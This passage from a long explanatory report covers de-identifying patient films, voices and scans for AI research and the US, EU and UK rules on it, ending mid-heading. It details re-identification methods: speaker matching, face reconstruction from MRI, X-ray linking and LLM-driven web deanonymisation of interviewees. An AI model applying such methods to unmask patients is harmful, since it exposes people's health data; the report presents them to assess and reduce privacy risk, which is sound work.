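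Because the expert considers the anticipated recipient, a recording might pass for release to a single university and fail for a public website. Some experts also set an end date for their findings, since computers improve and more personal data become public. After that date, an expert must reassess any future releases, but the hospital does not have to recall copies it has already sent. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains under either method.

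### Is a voice file a voice print?

HIPAA doesn't define "voice print", which usually means a set of measurements that software computes from speech to recognise the speaker. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) ran clinical recordings through software that reduces each clip to 192 numbers. On a narrow reading, those numbers are a voice print and Ruth's audio file is not.

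The Code of Federal Regulations' *Biometric identifiers* (2025), part of a separate US rule on sending Americans' data to certain foreign countries, supports the narrow reading because it has the same enrolment condition as the NIH draft. But HIPAA's list has no such condition and serves a different purpose.

The broad reading is more convincing in practice, because anyone who has the audio can compute the 192 numbers with free software. Deleting the numbers does not protect patients if the hospital still releases the audio. The broad reading also fits the positions of WHO and UW Medicine on voices. UW Medicine requires staff to make sure the recipient cannot undo the masking.

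Even if a raw recording is not a voice print, it may still fall under the last item on the list, "any other unique identifying" characteristic. A hospital that wants to release unaltered speech would therefore do better to use the expert route, which Wiepert and colleagues think may work for some recordings.

### Matching patients' speech to named speakers

Wiepert and colleagues imagined an attacker who collects recordings of named speakers from the web and uses them to identify as many people as possible in a shared medical dataset. To test this, they used YouTube interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities. They put most of the speakers in a named collection and others in an unnamed one, with only five people in both.

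With 1,000 named and 163 unnamed speakers, the software found about two of the five people and made almost no false matches. With 6,000 named and 1,000 unnamed speakers, it still found about two but made 1.41 false matches for every true one, so an attacker could trust a match less in the larger collections.

The team then used Mayo Clinic recordings of 941 people, most of whom had a speech disorder. The named collection contained up to 500 people repeating sentences, and the unnamed one contained 55 people, again with five in both. When the unnamed people also repeated a sentence, two-thirds of the matches were right. When they held a long "aaah" instead, the software made about 98 false matches for each true one. When both collections consisted of "aaah" recordings, it made only 0.39 false matches for each true one.

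Researchers often use recordings of a sustained vowel to study speech in Parkinson's disease, so a hospital might want to release only those. They would be fairly safe until someone published vowel recordings labelled with speakers' names, which could be matched to the patients' recordings.

The team concluded that the practical risk appears small because most patients probably have no named recording online. That conclusion depends on few people appearing in both the named and unnamed collections. When the researchers made every unnamed celebrity appear in the named collection, fewer than one match in 100 was false. A volunteer in the Parkinson's study who also runs a YouTube channel about the disease is much closer to this case. Progressive disease may offer some protection because it can change a voice over months or years, but the experiment did not measure that.

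### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker has a clip of an unnamed patient and a pool of named recordings that includes the patient. The software accepts the true speaker 90 per cent of the time (h) and any given wrong speaker 0.1 per cent of the time (f). If the pool holds N people, the expected share of accepted matches that are right is:

h ÷ (h + f × (N − 1))

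With 100,000 people, the attacker can expect 0.9 true matches and about 100 false ones, so a match is right about 1 per cent of the time. With 50 people and equally accurate software, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05, and a match is right about 95 per cent of the time.

An attacker can get from the large pool to the small one with a few ordinary facts. Suppose that half the pool are women, one person in ten was born in the same decade as the patient, and one in 100 lives in the same area:

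| What the attacker knows | People left in the pool | Expected false matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Sex | 50,000 | 50 | 2% |
| Sex and decade of birth | 5,000 | 5 | 15% |
| Sex, decade of birth and area | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |

A rare diagnosis can narrow a recording to a small group of patients. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a state of five million people has about 50 patients, and Safe Harbor lets a hospital publish both the state and the diagnosis. A doctor's name can also narrow the group. HHS does not explicitly require hospitals to remove doctors' names, so if a patient thanks her neurologist by name, the recording may reveal her clinic, which may have only a few dozen patients like her. The hospital would have to consider whether keeping the name violates the rule on actual knowledge.

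The 95 per cent figure applies only if the attacker has a named recording of the patient. If there is a one in ten chance that the patient is among the 50 people, a match is right about 64 per cent of the time. People of the same age with the same disorder may also sound more alike than strangers do, which would produce more false matches. A false match could still do harm by leading an employer or relative to believe that a healthy person is ill.

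Real software can do much better than this example. With the strict setting Wiepert and colleagues used for the celebrities, the software made about one false match per 2.5 million comparisons, but it missed about three of the five people it should have found. An attacker who accepts missing many patients can therefore search much larger pools.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Some medical images can identify people even though they contain no photograph. A head MRI scan records the skin as well as the brain, so software can reconstruct the face. Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers and used face-recognition software to compare them with the volunteers' photographs. The software ranked the correct photograph first for 70 of them (83 per cent). With only 84 candidates, this was easier than searching a whole city.

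In a 2021 follow-up with 157 volunteers, the team's software matched 97 per cent of unaltered head scans to the right photograph. After popular tools had removed the faces, it still matched 28 to 38 per cent. Replacing each face with an average one protected people about as well as the best removal tool, and generally altered automated brain measurements slightly less. Removing faces is worthwhile, but a hospital shouldn't tell participants that their scans are anonymous as a result.

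Chest X-rays don't show a face, but a neural network can still match X-rays of the same patient. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Reports*, trained a network to do this on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. When they searched with one X-ray, the top result was another image of the same patient more than 99 per cent of the time. The searches covered only patients who had another image to find, so they were easier than a search in which the patient might be absent.

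The New Zealand case involved the same ability. A researcher had de-identified and shared chest X-rays, and a later project linked them. Another hospital or an insurer that holds a patient's named X-ray might learn any diagnosis attached to that patient's released images. WHO describes identification as possible but reports no case of it.

WHO says the health service's current governance rules would not allow the release. Neither the ethics board's approval nor the removal of names protected the patients against a technique that came later.

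### Searching transcripts with language models

A hospital could release only the transcripts, but it would first need to remove the names, and automatic tools can miss many of them. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one neural tool found only 39 per cent of the names in PhysioNet's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent. The neural tool had been trained on different notes, so a hospital should first test any tool on a sample of its own transcripts.

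A patient may still be identifiable after every name has been removed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer, whom a rare diagnosis, a named specialist facility and a treatment date can together identify even after software has removed the standard identifiers. Safe Harbor bars exact dates, but a conversation may reveal one indirectly, as when a parent mentions that treatment began on the day of a well-known storm.

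Language models make it easy to follow such clues. Anthropic, an AI company, released partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave profiles based on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research to a language model that could search the web. The model named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, but they had to check them by hand, so the exact success rate is uncertain.

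Lermen and colleagues also tested the method on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, whose identities they knew. After they removed direct identifiers from the profiles, the model correctly named 226 of the users, at a cost of $1 to $4 per search. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. In a separate test on a fixed set of profiles, the researchers compared their method with an older matching technique. With both set so that 99 per cent of their matches were right, the new method found 45.1 per cent of the true matches and the older one found 0.1 per cent.

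Scientists are unusually easy to identify from interviews because they discuss the same projects in their published papers. A retired bus driver with Parkinson's disease has no such publications, but might tell a neurologist about a village, a former employer and a fall at a daughter's wedding, any of which could also appear in a local newspaper. Jiang, Liu and colleagues re-identified individual patients from medical notes after removing identifiers. They argue that Safe Harbor was designed for tables of data and overlooks how the details left in a patient's notes correlate with identity.

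Consent forms may also give people the wrong impression. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an earlier attack on the scientists' interviews and notes that the script for another group in the same release included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". If the hospital plans to publish transcripts, it should tell patients that someone might identify them from their stories even after staff remove their names.

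The hospital can also try such an attack itself before releasing anything. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* describes software that imitates an attacker and lists candidate patients for each document, with a known probability that the list includes the true patient. If the list has only three names, the hospital can remove more details or withhold the document. The result depends on the candidate database and the simulated attacker, so a better attack could still succeed even when the list is long.

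### Hiding the face and body

Blurring is the most familiar way to hide a face in a video, but *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) showed that neural networks trained on blurred or pixelated pictures could still recognise many people. A solid black box over the face leaves much less to recognise. Either method suits recordings used to model walking, but not those used to model facial expression.

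Replacing the face with a synthetic one that copies its movements could keep more of the signal. But the software might smooth out the stiffness a neurologist is looking for, or make a still face look more expressive than it is. The hospital could test this by having neurologists score the original and altered films separately, without knowing how colleagues scored the other version. If the scores differ much, researchers shouldn't train a medical model on the altered films.

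A synthetic face also leaves the patient's clothes, home and way of walking in view. A pose skeleton removes more, because the software tracks the patient's joints and saves only their positions, which appear as a moving stick figure. This keeps stride length, speed and arm swing, but it can lose a finger tremor unless the software also tracks the fingers.

Some people can still be recognised by their gait. *GaitGraph* (Teepe et al., 2021) tested software that uses only pose skeletons on recordings of 50 people. The software identified the walker in about 88 per cent of normal walks, but in only about 66 per cent when people wore coats. To recognise Ruth, an attacker would need a film of her walking that is labelled with her name, and for most people such films are harder to find than photographs of their face. Pose skeletons are therefore one of the better options for the walking part of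 the study, as long as the hospital treats them as lower-risk data and not as anonymous.

### Changing the voice

Speech is harder to protect because the sound that identifies a patient may also show the disease. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of changing a voice on 14 medical tasks in five languages. One task was to recognise Parkinson's disease in recordings from 112 Spanish speakers.

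They measured privacy by the equal error rate, the point at which speaker-recognition software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the true speaker. A rate of 0 per cent means perfect recognition, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The first three methods in the table are simple changes to the sound, and the other two generate new speech:

| Method | Change to the voice | Equal error rate | Effect on medical information |
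|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch shift | Raises men's voices and lowers women's by three semitones | Generally above 40% | Keeps the pattern of pitch but makes words harder to transcribe |
| Frequency scaling | Stretches the sound's frequencies by 10% | Lowest of the simple methods | Best of the simple methods at keeping words and emotion |
| Resonance shift | Alters the resonances of the throat and mouth | 35% on one depression task | Relatively small losses for voice disorders |
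| Voice conversion | Replaces the voice with another speaker's | 43–51% | Significant losses for voice disorders |
| Transcription and synthesis | Converts speech to text, then reads it in a synthetic voice | 34–54% | Reduces detection of voice disorders almost to chance |

The last method performed better on tasks that depend mainly on what people say, but it did badly on some reading tests, where everyone says the same words and the useful differences are in rhythm and tone. Doctors who listened to altered recordings from a suicide-risk study gave them 4.78 out of 5 for keeping the meaning of the speech and 3.56 for keeping its sound.

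No single method worked for every illness, so Cui and colleagues built an AI agent that chooses a method for each task, checks the result and retries if needed. They counted a task as a success if the equal error rate was at least 20 per cent and diagnostic accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Two tasks also required the agent to find private details in the spoken words. The agent succeeded on all 14 tasks, while the best single method succeeded on eight. However, the agent could retry each task up to seven times and the single methods used fixed settings, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts.

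The 20 per cent threshold is an improvement, but it does not make a recording anonymous. In the illustrative pool of 50 people, software that accepts the true speaker 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time produces matches that are right about 7.5 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent but still above the 2 per cent expected from guessing. An attacker could also choose a stricter setting and act only on the strongest matches, which would be right more often. When Cui and colleagues trained an attacker on altered speech, the average equal error rate across the tasks was 33.8 per cent.

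Average results can hide the people who are easiest to recognise. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers were consistently easy or hard to identify, and that each person's risk depended strongly on the attack and the method of alteration. Removing a few distinctive voices therefore doesn't make the others safe. The hospital should test more than one kind of attack and report results for the worst-protected speakers as well as the average.

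Three other problems affect the Parkinson's recordings. A recipient who knows that the hospital shifted every voice by three semitones can reverse most of the change, so a fixed pitch shift would probably fail UW Medicine's test that nobody can undo the masking. Speech-recognition software also makes more mistakes with severely impaired speech, which can spoil both the new voice and the search for names. Finally, Cui and colleagues chose each method to preserve one diagnosis. If the hospital alters recordings so that they still show Parkinson's disease, a later team studying depression may find that the signs it needs are gone. The approach is therefore a poor fit for a dataset intended for many uses.

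Changing the voice in a recording also leaves the words intact unless someone removes private details separately. On calls to a psychological crisis line, an agent that finds these details scored 0.861 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of private details it found with the share of its choices that were right, while an older tool scored 0.570. The agent did well but still made mistakes, and doctors rated the protection of spoken details lower for these long, unscripted calls than for a short speech test. They considered recordings from three datasets acceptable to share with outside researchers under a data use agreement, which is a much lower standard than public release would require.

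### Sharing measurements or keeping the recordings in place

The hospital could release only features, meaning measurements taken from a recording, such as walking speed, the length of pauses or the number of steps in a turn. These reveal much less than the recording itself and can be enough to repeat an analysis. But other researchers can then study only what the hospital chose to measure. If they later discover that blinking predicts how the disease progresses, a file without blink measurements won't help them.

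Features computed from a recording can also identify the patient. For example, speaker-recognition software computes 192 numbers from a clip to identify the speaker. Before releasing any features, the hospital should run a matching test on them, as it would on the recordings.

The main alternative to altering the data is to keep it in a secure computing environment like the All of Us platform. This preserves the full medical signal, but the recordings remain identifiable, and a researcher could still recognise a neighbour. Staff must also check the results that researchers take away, and a careless check could let through a trained model or a still image.

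For the Parkinson's study, the hospital could publish walking measurements, give pose skeletons and altered speech to approved researchers, and keep the original films on its own servers. HHS warns that an expert who approves several versions of the same data must make sure that recipients can't combine them to identify someone. The hospital should therefore give Ruth a different random code in each version, because a shared code would let a researcher link her walk, voice and age.

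## How do the rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom differ?

In the United States, the protection of a patient recording depends largely on who holds it. HIPAA may stop applying when a hospital passes the recording to a technology company, and the company may never have been subject to the Common Rule. In Europe, the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether a hospital, a university or a start-up holds it. A European team therefore needs a legal ground for handling the recordings as well as any ethics approval that national law requires.

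The duties fall mainly on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Under the EDPB draft, a university that hires a company to analyse customer records is a controller even if it never sees the records. A laboratory therefore cannot avoid the rules by sending its training code to the hospital and receiving only the finished model. If several organisations jointly decide why and how to use the data, a patient can claim compensation from any of them for damage, whereas HIPAA gives patients no right to sue.

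The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, so the two systems use mostly the same terms. They differ mainly in their rules on health research. The EU leaves much of this to its member states. The UK adds a separate, judge-made duty of confidence, and England and Wales have a special procedure for setting it aside.

### Two legal grounds and a set of safeguards

For the Parkinson's recordings, the hospital first needs a ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Three are realistic:

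| Ground | Who might use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A team that meets its participants | People must be free to refuse, and can withdraw |
| Task in the public interest | Public hospitals and universities, and private bodies whose work a law covers | National or EU law must provide for the task |
| Legitimate interest | Companies and private institutes | The benefit must not be outweighed by the patients' interests and rights |

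The European Data Protection Board lets controllers give research, including commercial research, considerable weight when they rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. Public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks.

The hospital also needs an exception under Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data. The prohibition covers information that someone could use to infer an illness, probably including a film of Ruth's tremor even without a diagnosis attached. The main exceptions for research are her explicit consent and an EU or national law that permits the research with suitable protections. Another exception covers information that patients have clearly made public themselves, which matters for the YouTube videos.

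National laws vary widely. Sweden requires its ethics authority to approve research that uses health data. Germany's 2024 Health Data Use Act lets hospitals study their own treatment records without consent but generally bars them from passing the records on. A Berlin hospital could therefore be allowed to train a model on a recording that a nearby university cannot use. The GDPR also lets each country add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, and the EDPB draft does not cover those conditions.

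Article 89 requires safeguards whichever grounds the hospital uses. Researchers must use anonymised data if that is enough for the study, and otherwise pseudonymised data if that is enough. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. For the Parkinson's study, this again favours using pose skeletons to study walking and allows faces only for studying facial movement.

Large-scale use of health data also requires a written impact assessment. The EDPB wants researchers to consider discrimination, stigma and effects on relatives as well as privacy. This goes further than the Common Rule, which limits consideration of long-range effects. However, the assessment centres on people in the data and those connected to them, so it may not cover a job applicant whom an employer later screens with the finished model.

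### Consent to take part is not GDPR consent

A patient may sign a form agreeing to be filmed while the hospital relies on public interest, not her consent, as its legal ground for using the film. Consent to take part in research protects her dignity and body, and comes from research ethics or from laws such as those on clinical trials. Consent under the GDPR is a possible legal ground for using personal data. It has its own conditions and must be explicit for health data.

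One signature rarely makes clear which kind a volunteer has given. If a team wants both, the EDPB draft allows one form as long as the two requests are easy to tell apart, though a particularly sensitive project may need a separate form. A team that doesn't rely on GDPR consent should avoid wording that suggests it does. Otherwise, a volunteer could reasonably think that withdrawing from the study ends the hospital's right to hold her film, when the hospital has a different ground for keeping it. (The rules on erasure are the same as those described earlier for withdrawal.)

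Consent is also a poor ground for some patients. The EDPB advises controllers not to rely on it when illness severely affects a person's capacity to decide. In one of its examples, an institute studying people with a neurological disease consults a patients' organisation, relies on explicit consent and leaves out those who cannot give it. A Parkinson's dataset built this way would miss many patients with dementia, so a model trained on it might work badly for them. A national research law that gives relatives a role would suit these patients better, in countries that have one.

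### What the EDPB counts as research

The research exceptions in the GDPR are generous enough that a company might want to call ordinary product development research. Guidelines 1/2026, which the board first announced in 2021 according to DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026), give six signs of genuine research:

- a methodical approach, such as a research plan
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
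- results that others can check and that the team shares, allowing for trade secrets
- qualified researchers who are free to choose their methods and publish
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if someone also hopes to profit
- the potential to produce new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project with all six signs is presumed to be research. One that lacks some can still qualify, but the controller has to justify it. The hospital's Parkinson's study would easily qualify. A start-up that trained a private screening tool and published nothing would struggle to show the third sign. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studying bias in AI models qualifies after it partners with a university, submits to ethics review and publishes a paper. Even if a company took these steps partly for appearances, they would still expose its work to outside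 scrutiny.

The GDPR normally requires a controller to check that a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The regulation presumes that genuine research is compatible, so the hospital can skip this check when it turns clinic films into research data. The presumption does not apply in the other direction, so the hospital has to do the check if it later wants to use research films for marketing.

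A hospital still needs a legal ground to reuse recordings for a compatible purpose. If it relied on public interest when it made the recordings, it can often do so again. If it relied on a patient's consent to one study, that consent does not cover an unrelated study, so the hospital needs new consent or another ground.

The hospital may keep films beyond their original purpose for specific future projects, or at least for a defined area of research that it can reasonably foresee. It cannot keep them indefinitely by labelling them "for research", and it should regularly review whether it still needs them, and in what form.

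The EDPB accepts broad consent to an area such as cancer research when the specific projects are not yet known, but not to "scientific research" in general. The hospital has to compensate for the less specific consent with other protections. The board's example is a network of university hospitals that share coded patient data. An ethics committee approves each project, a website lists the projects, and patients can get details by newsletter. The consent covers data from five years of treatment, after which the hospitals ask again. They also ask again if the network adds a medical discipline that the original consent did not cover.

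The European model has fewer requirements at the time of consent than broad consent under the Common Rule, but more afterwards. Patients have a real chance to change their minds if they read the newsletter. The board also allows dynamic consent, described earlier, either alone or with broad consent.

Under the draft, researchers should also not give participants the impression that their data will be anonymised if it will only be pseudonymised. This misleading promise is common in consent forms.

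The consultation on the guidelines closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). The April draft still appears to be the latest version, so a hospital can use it as a good indication of regulators' views, though some wording will probably change.

### Are coded data personal for someone without the key?

European lawyers disagreed for years about whether pseudonymised data remain personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. The Court of Justice addressed the question in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank.

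The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español in 2017. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and Deloitte had no access to the key to those codes, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about the transfer. The General Court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

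Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three conclusions by the court. People's opinions are information about them, and pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient. The duty to inform people applies when the data are collected, so the SRB could not rely on Deloitte's inability to decode the comments.

Suppose the Parkinson's hospital sends a university Ruth's wrist-sensor readings under a random code. If the university has no realistic way to identify her, the readings may not be personal data for the university, and most GDPR duties would not apply to it. They remain personal data for the hospital, which has the key and must tell Ruth that the university is receiving them. Replacing her name with a code does little to take her film outside the GDPR, because her face can identify her without the key.

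The ruling also makes a recording's status more likely to change. A university that cannot identify anyone today may acquire a named dataset next year that might let it do so. The hospital should therefore keep a contract in place even when it believes the recipient cannot identify patients.

The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026, with comments due by 30 October. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), says the draft takes account of the SRB ruling. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says the board is still cautious, but that its method is more structured and practical than the one in the 2014 opinion, which the draft updates.

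### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The Commission also proposed a legal definition of scientific research.

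In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed a position that keeps the existing definition instead of the narrower one and adds provisions on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The EDPB and the EDPS had also warned against the narrower definition. The SRB ruling stands whether or not the definition changes.

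The Council's text on AI is more contentious. noyb, the privacy group led by the activist Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically treat AI companies' use of personal data as a legitimate interest and add no material safeguards. Supporters say the package would cut paperwork while keeping high privacy standards. noyb's criticism is persuasive for ordinary data such as old social media posts. Patient recordings have more protection because legitimate interest satisfies Article 6 but not Article 9.

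The Council would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards, White reports. The Commission's original version limited this exception to sensitive data left in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out, so it would not have helped a hospital that collects health data on purpose. If the final law is broader, companies could have a new route to medical recordings.

None of this is law yet. Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and its internal talks have paused because of divisions in the largest party group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

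### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), a regulation already in force, will require most holders of electronic health data to supply them for research when a public authority approves the use. At present, a hospital can usually refuse to share its archive. The new rules apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, and from 26 March 2031 for some others, including genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts.

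Suppose a university wants the 5,000 clinic films after that date, and they are part of the hospital's electronic records. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The hospital describes its data for a public catalogue.
2. The university applies to a national health data access body, stating its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards.
3. The access body checks the application and, if it approves, issues a data permit. It normally has three months to decide.
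4. The hospital sends the data to the access body, which makes them available in a secure processing environment, similar to the All of Us platform.
5. The university may take out only results that contain no personal data.

Permitted purposes include training and testing AI for healthcare. Nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums, make hiring decisions that harm a person, or advertise. The company in the earlier example, which wanted to screen callers to an insurance line, would probably have its application rejected, so the decision would not be left to the hospital's committee.

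Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Opting out does not undo uses that an access body has already approved, and a country may override an opt-out for certain important public purposes under strict conditions. Patients who don't opt out are included without being asked, which gives researchers more complete data but puts the burden on patients to learn about the system and act.

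The EHDS leaves some questions about video open. An access body would have to decide whether 5,000 films of faces count as pseudonymised data and whether the university could do its research with less data. It would also have to inspect trained models before they leave the secure environment, and a new public office may lack the technical skill to do so.

### British ethics review and the duty of confidence

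In the UK, a study that recruits National Health Service (NHS) patients needs a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee. The Health Research Authority (HRA) runs the research ethics service in England. Research that only reuses care records generally doesn't need this review if the researchers cannot identify the patients. The American rule is similar, and both are hard to apply to films of faces because a face can identify a patient.

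Some of the 200 volunteers may lose the capacity to consent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets research include such people if an approved ethics committee agrees and the study meets certain conditions. Researchers must ask a relative, friend or other suitable person what the patient would have wanted. That person advises the researchers but does not consent on the patient's behalf.

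A team with a legal ground under the UK GDPR must still comply with the common law duty of confidence, which covers information that a patient gives a doctor in private. Sharing this information with others who treat the patient is usually acceptable, because patients expect it and so imply their consent. That expectation does not extend to research, so the team needs explicit consent, a legal provision that permits disclosure or, in rare cases, an overriding public interest.

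This distinction mattered in the transfer of records to DeepMind, described earlier. The National Data Guardian, who advises the government on patient confidentiality, concluded that the hospital could not rely on implied consent because the records were being used to test an app, not to treat patients.

A British university will therefore often ask Ruth for consent to satisfy research ethics and the duty of confidence, while relying on public interest as its legal basis under the UK GDPR. To use her health data, it also relies on a research condition in the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires the research to be in the public interest.

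### Section 251 and the national opt-out

If researchers cannot ask patients for consent, section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the duty of confidence to be set aside in England and Wales. The team applies to the HRA, which takes advice from the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), a panel of professionals and lay members. The study must serve a medical purpose, and the team must show that it has no practicable alternative, such as asking for consent or using anonymous data. An ethics committee must also approve the study. Scotland has its own panel for requests to use NHS data.

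Section 251 resembles a waiver of consent, but a separate national body advises on applications and the HRA publishes a register of approvals. Applicants normally have to explain how they have involved patients, how they will inform people and how those people can object. They also have to report back each year. An American hospital's own board can grant the equivalent waiver with much less publicity.

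Since 2018, patients in England have also been able to refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning through the national data opt-out. Around one in 20 has done so. The opt-out normally applies when researchers rely on section 251. It does not apply if a patient has agreed to a particular study or if the recipient cannot identify anyone from the data. Patients who believe they have opted out of research may therefore still be in a de-identified dataset, which became a serious problem in the Foresight case.

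### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Parliament amended the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, and three of them affect research:

- Scientific research now means anything that can "reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not.
- People can consent to an area of research if its exact purposes are not yet clear and the request meets recognised ethical standards.
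- Controllers that collected data directly from people no longer have to notify them individually of a new research use if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must protect those people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

The Act also gathers the research safeguards in one place. Researchers must use data that do not identify anyone if such data are enough for the research. They must avoid causing substantial damage or distress, and may not use personal data to make decisions about particular people except in approved medical research.

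The British definition of scientific research is easier to meet than the EDPB's six signs. The House of Lords voted to add a public-interest requirement to the bill, worried that AI companies would describe product development as science, but the Commons removed the requirement. This matters less for patient recordings, because research that counts as scientific must still be in the public interest to meet the condition for health data.

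### Foresight

In May 2025, researchers led by University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a generative AI model called Foresight on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people in England. The records contained coded events such as hospital admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, but no film or audio. Foresight, which the team built on Meta's open model Llama 2, predicts a patient's next medical event, somewhat as a chatbot predicts the next word.

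The project had several of the safeguards described above. The researchers worked in NHS England's secure environment, and Meta could not see the records. An ethics committee had approved the wider research programme, and a board that included members of the public approved individual projects. Defenders argued that a model needs data on this scale to learn about rare diseases and small ethnic groups, for which existing tools often work poorly.

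General practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them. Some of the data came from GP records that the NHS had gathered for COVID-19 research. A committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked whether a general predictive model fell within that purpose, and in June 2025 NHS England paused the project while it looked into the concerns. The NHS had treated the data as de-identified, so the national opt-out did not apply. Privacy researchers warned that detailed medical histories can identify people even without their names, and that generative models can memorise their training data.

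The secure environment makes theft and misuse less likely, but it has no bearing on whether patients and doctors were told about this purpose. The researchers limited the work to questions about COVID-19, which supports their claim to have stayed within the rules. Many patients, however, would not have guessed that "COVID-19 research" included training a model on their whole medical history. Nobody has shown publicly that Foresight reveals a real patient's record, but the researchers had not yet tested for memorisation when they announced the project, so the absence of a known leak is weak reassurance.

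The opt-out in the European Health Data Space (EHDS) covers pseudonymised data, so patients who had used it would normally be left out of an AI project's training set. The English opt-out no longer applies once the NHS has removed names, and most large AI projects begin after that point.

### The 5,000 clinic recordings in both systems

In the earlier example, the hospital could reach 3,500 of the patients in the clinic films, but 900 had moved and 600 had died. American researchers at the hospital could use the films without asking any patients for consent if exemption 4 applied and a board waived HIPAA's authorization requirement.

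In an EU country, the hospital would first check national law. If that law allows research on treatment records without consent, a public hospital can rely on public interest and the research exception for health data. Otherwise, the hospital needs explicit consent and could use only the 2,100 films from the earlier example.

Even without consent, the hospital must inform patients before it begins. Under the EDPB draft, it should make reasonable efforts to find current addresses. In a country with a good population register or a national system of electronic mailboxes, it could probably contact most of the 900. It could try to reach the rest through its website, notices in clinics, local newspapers and a patients' association. Informing patients is much easier than asking for consent, because the study can go ahead without their replies. If 5 per cent of the 3,500 patients objected and the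 hospital honoured every objection, it would keep 3,325 of their films.

In England, researchers from outside the patients' care team would need section 251 support and a favourable ethics opinion to watch the films. The CAG would probably ask why the team could not write to the patients who still attend the clinic. The hospital would also have to remove the films of anyone who had used the national opt-out, perhaps 250 of the 5,000 patients.

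| Question | EU country with a suitable research law | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the use? | An ethics board or another body, depending on national law | An ethics committee, and the HRA on the CAG's advice |
| Must patients consent? | No | No, if section 251 support is in place |
| Must the hospital inform them? | Yes, individually where reasonable and otherwise publicly | Yes, though a public notice may be enough |
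| Can they refuse? | They can object, but the hospital may sometimes override them | Through the national opt-out, and usually through one for the study |
| What about the 600 who died? | The GDPR does not apply, but national or medical secrecy law may | The UK GDPR does not apply, but the duty of confidence may |

The films would be hard to publish under either system. The EDPB considers publishing directly identifying data normally suitable only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the person's consent. Section 251 support covers a described use by named recipients, so it would not cover an open download. The hospital could train its model on most of the archive in either place, but would probably have to keep the films in a secure environment. To send them to a partner abroad, it would also have to meet the rules on international transfers.

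## What do other countries require, and which rules govern a cross-border study?

If the American hospital in the Parkinson's example asks a partner abroad for films, the study must also satisfy the partner's ethics board and its country's privacy law, and the hospital's own approval seldom replaces either. Most countries based their research rules on the same international texts, so their boards ask similar questions about old patient recordings. Their answers differ most on whether removing names ends the need for review and when researchers may proceed without consent.

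### Privately held recordings in nine systems

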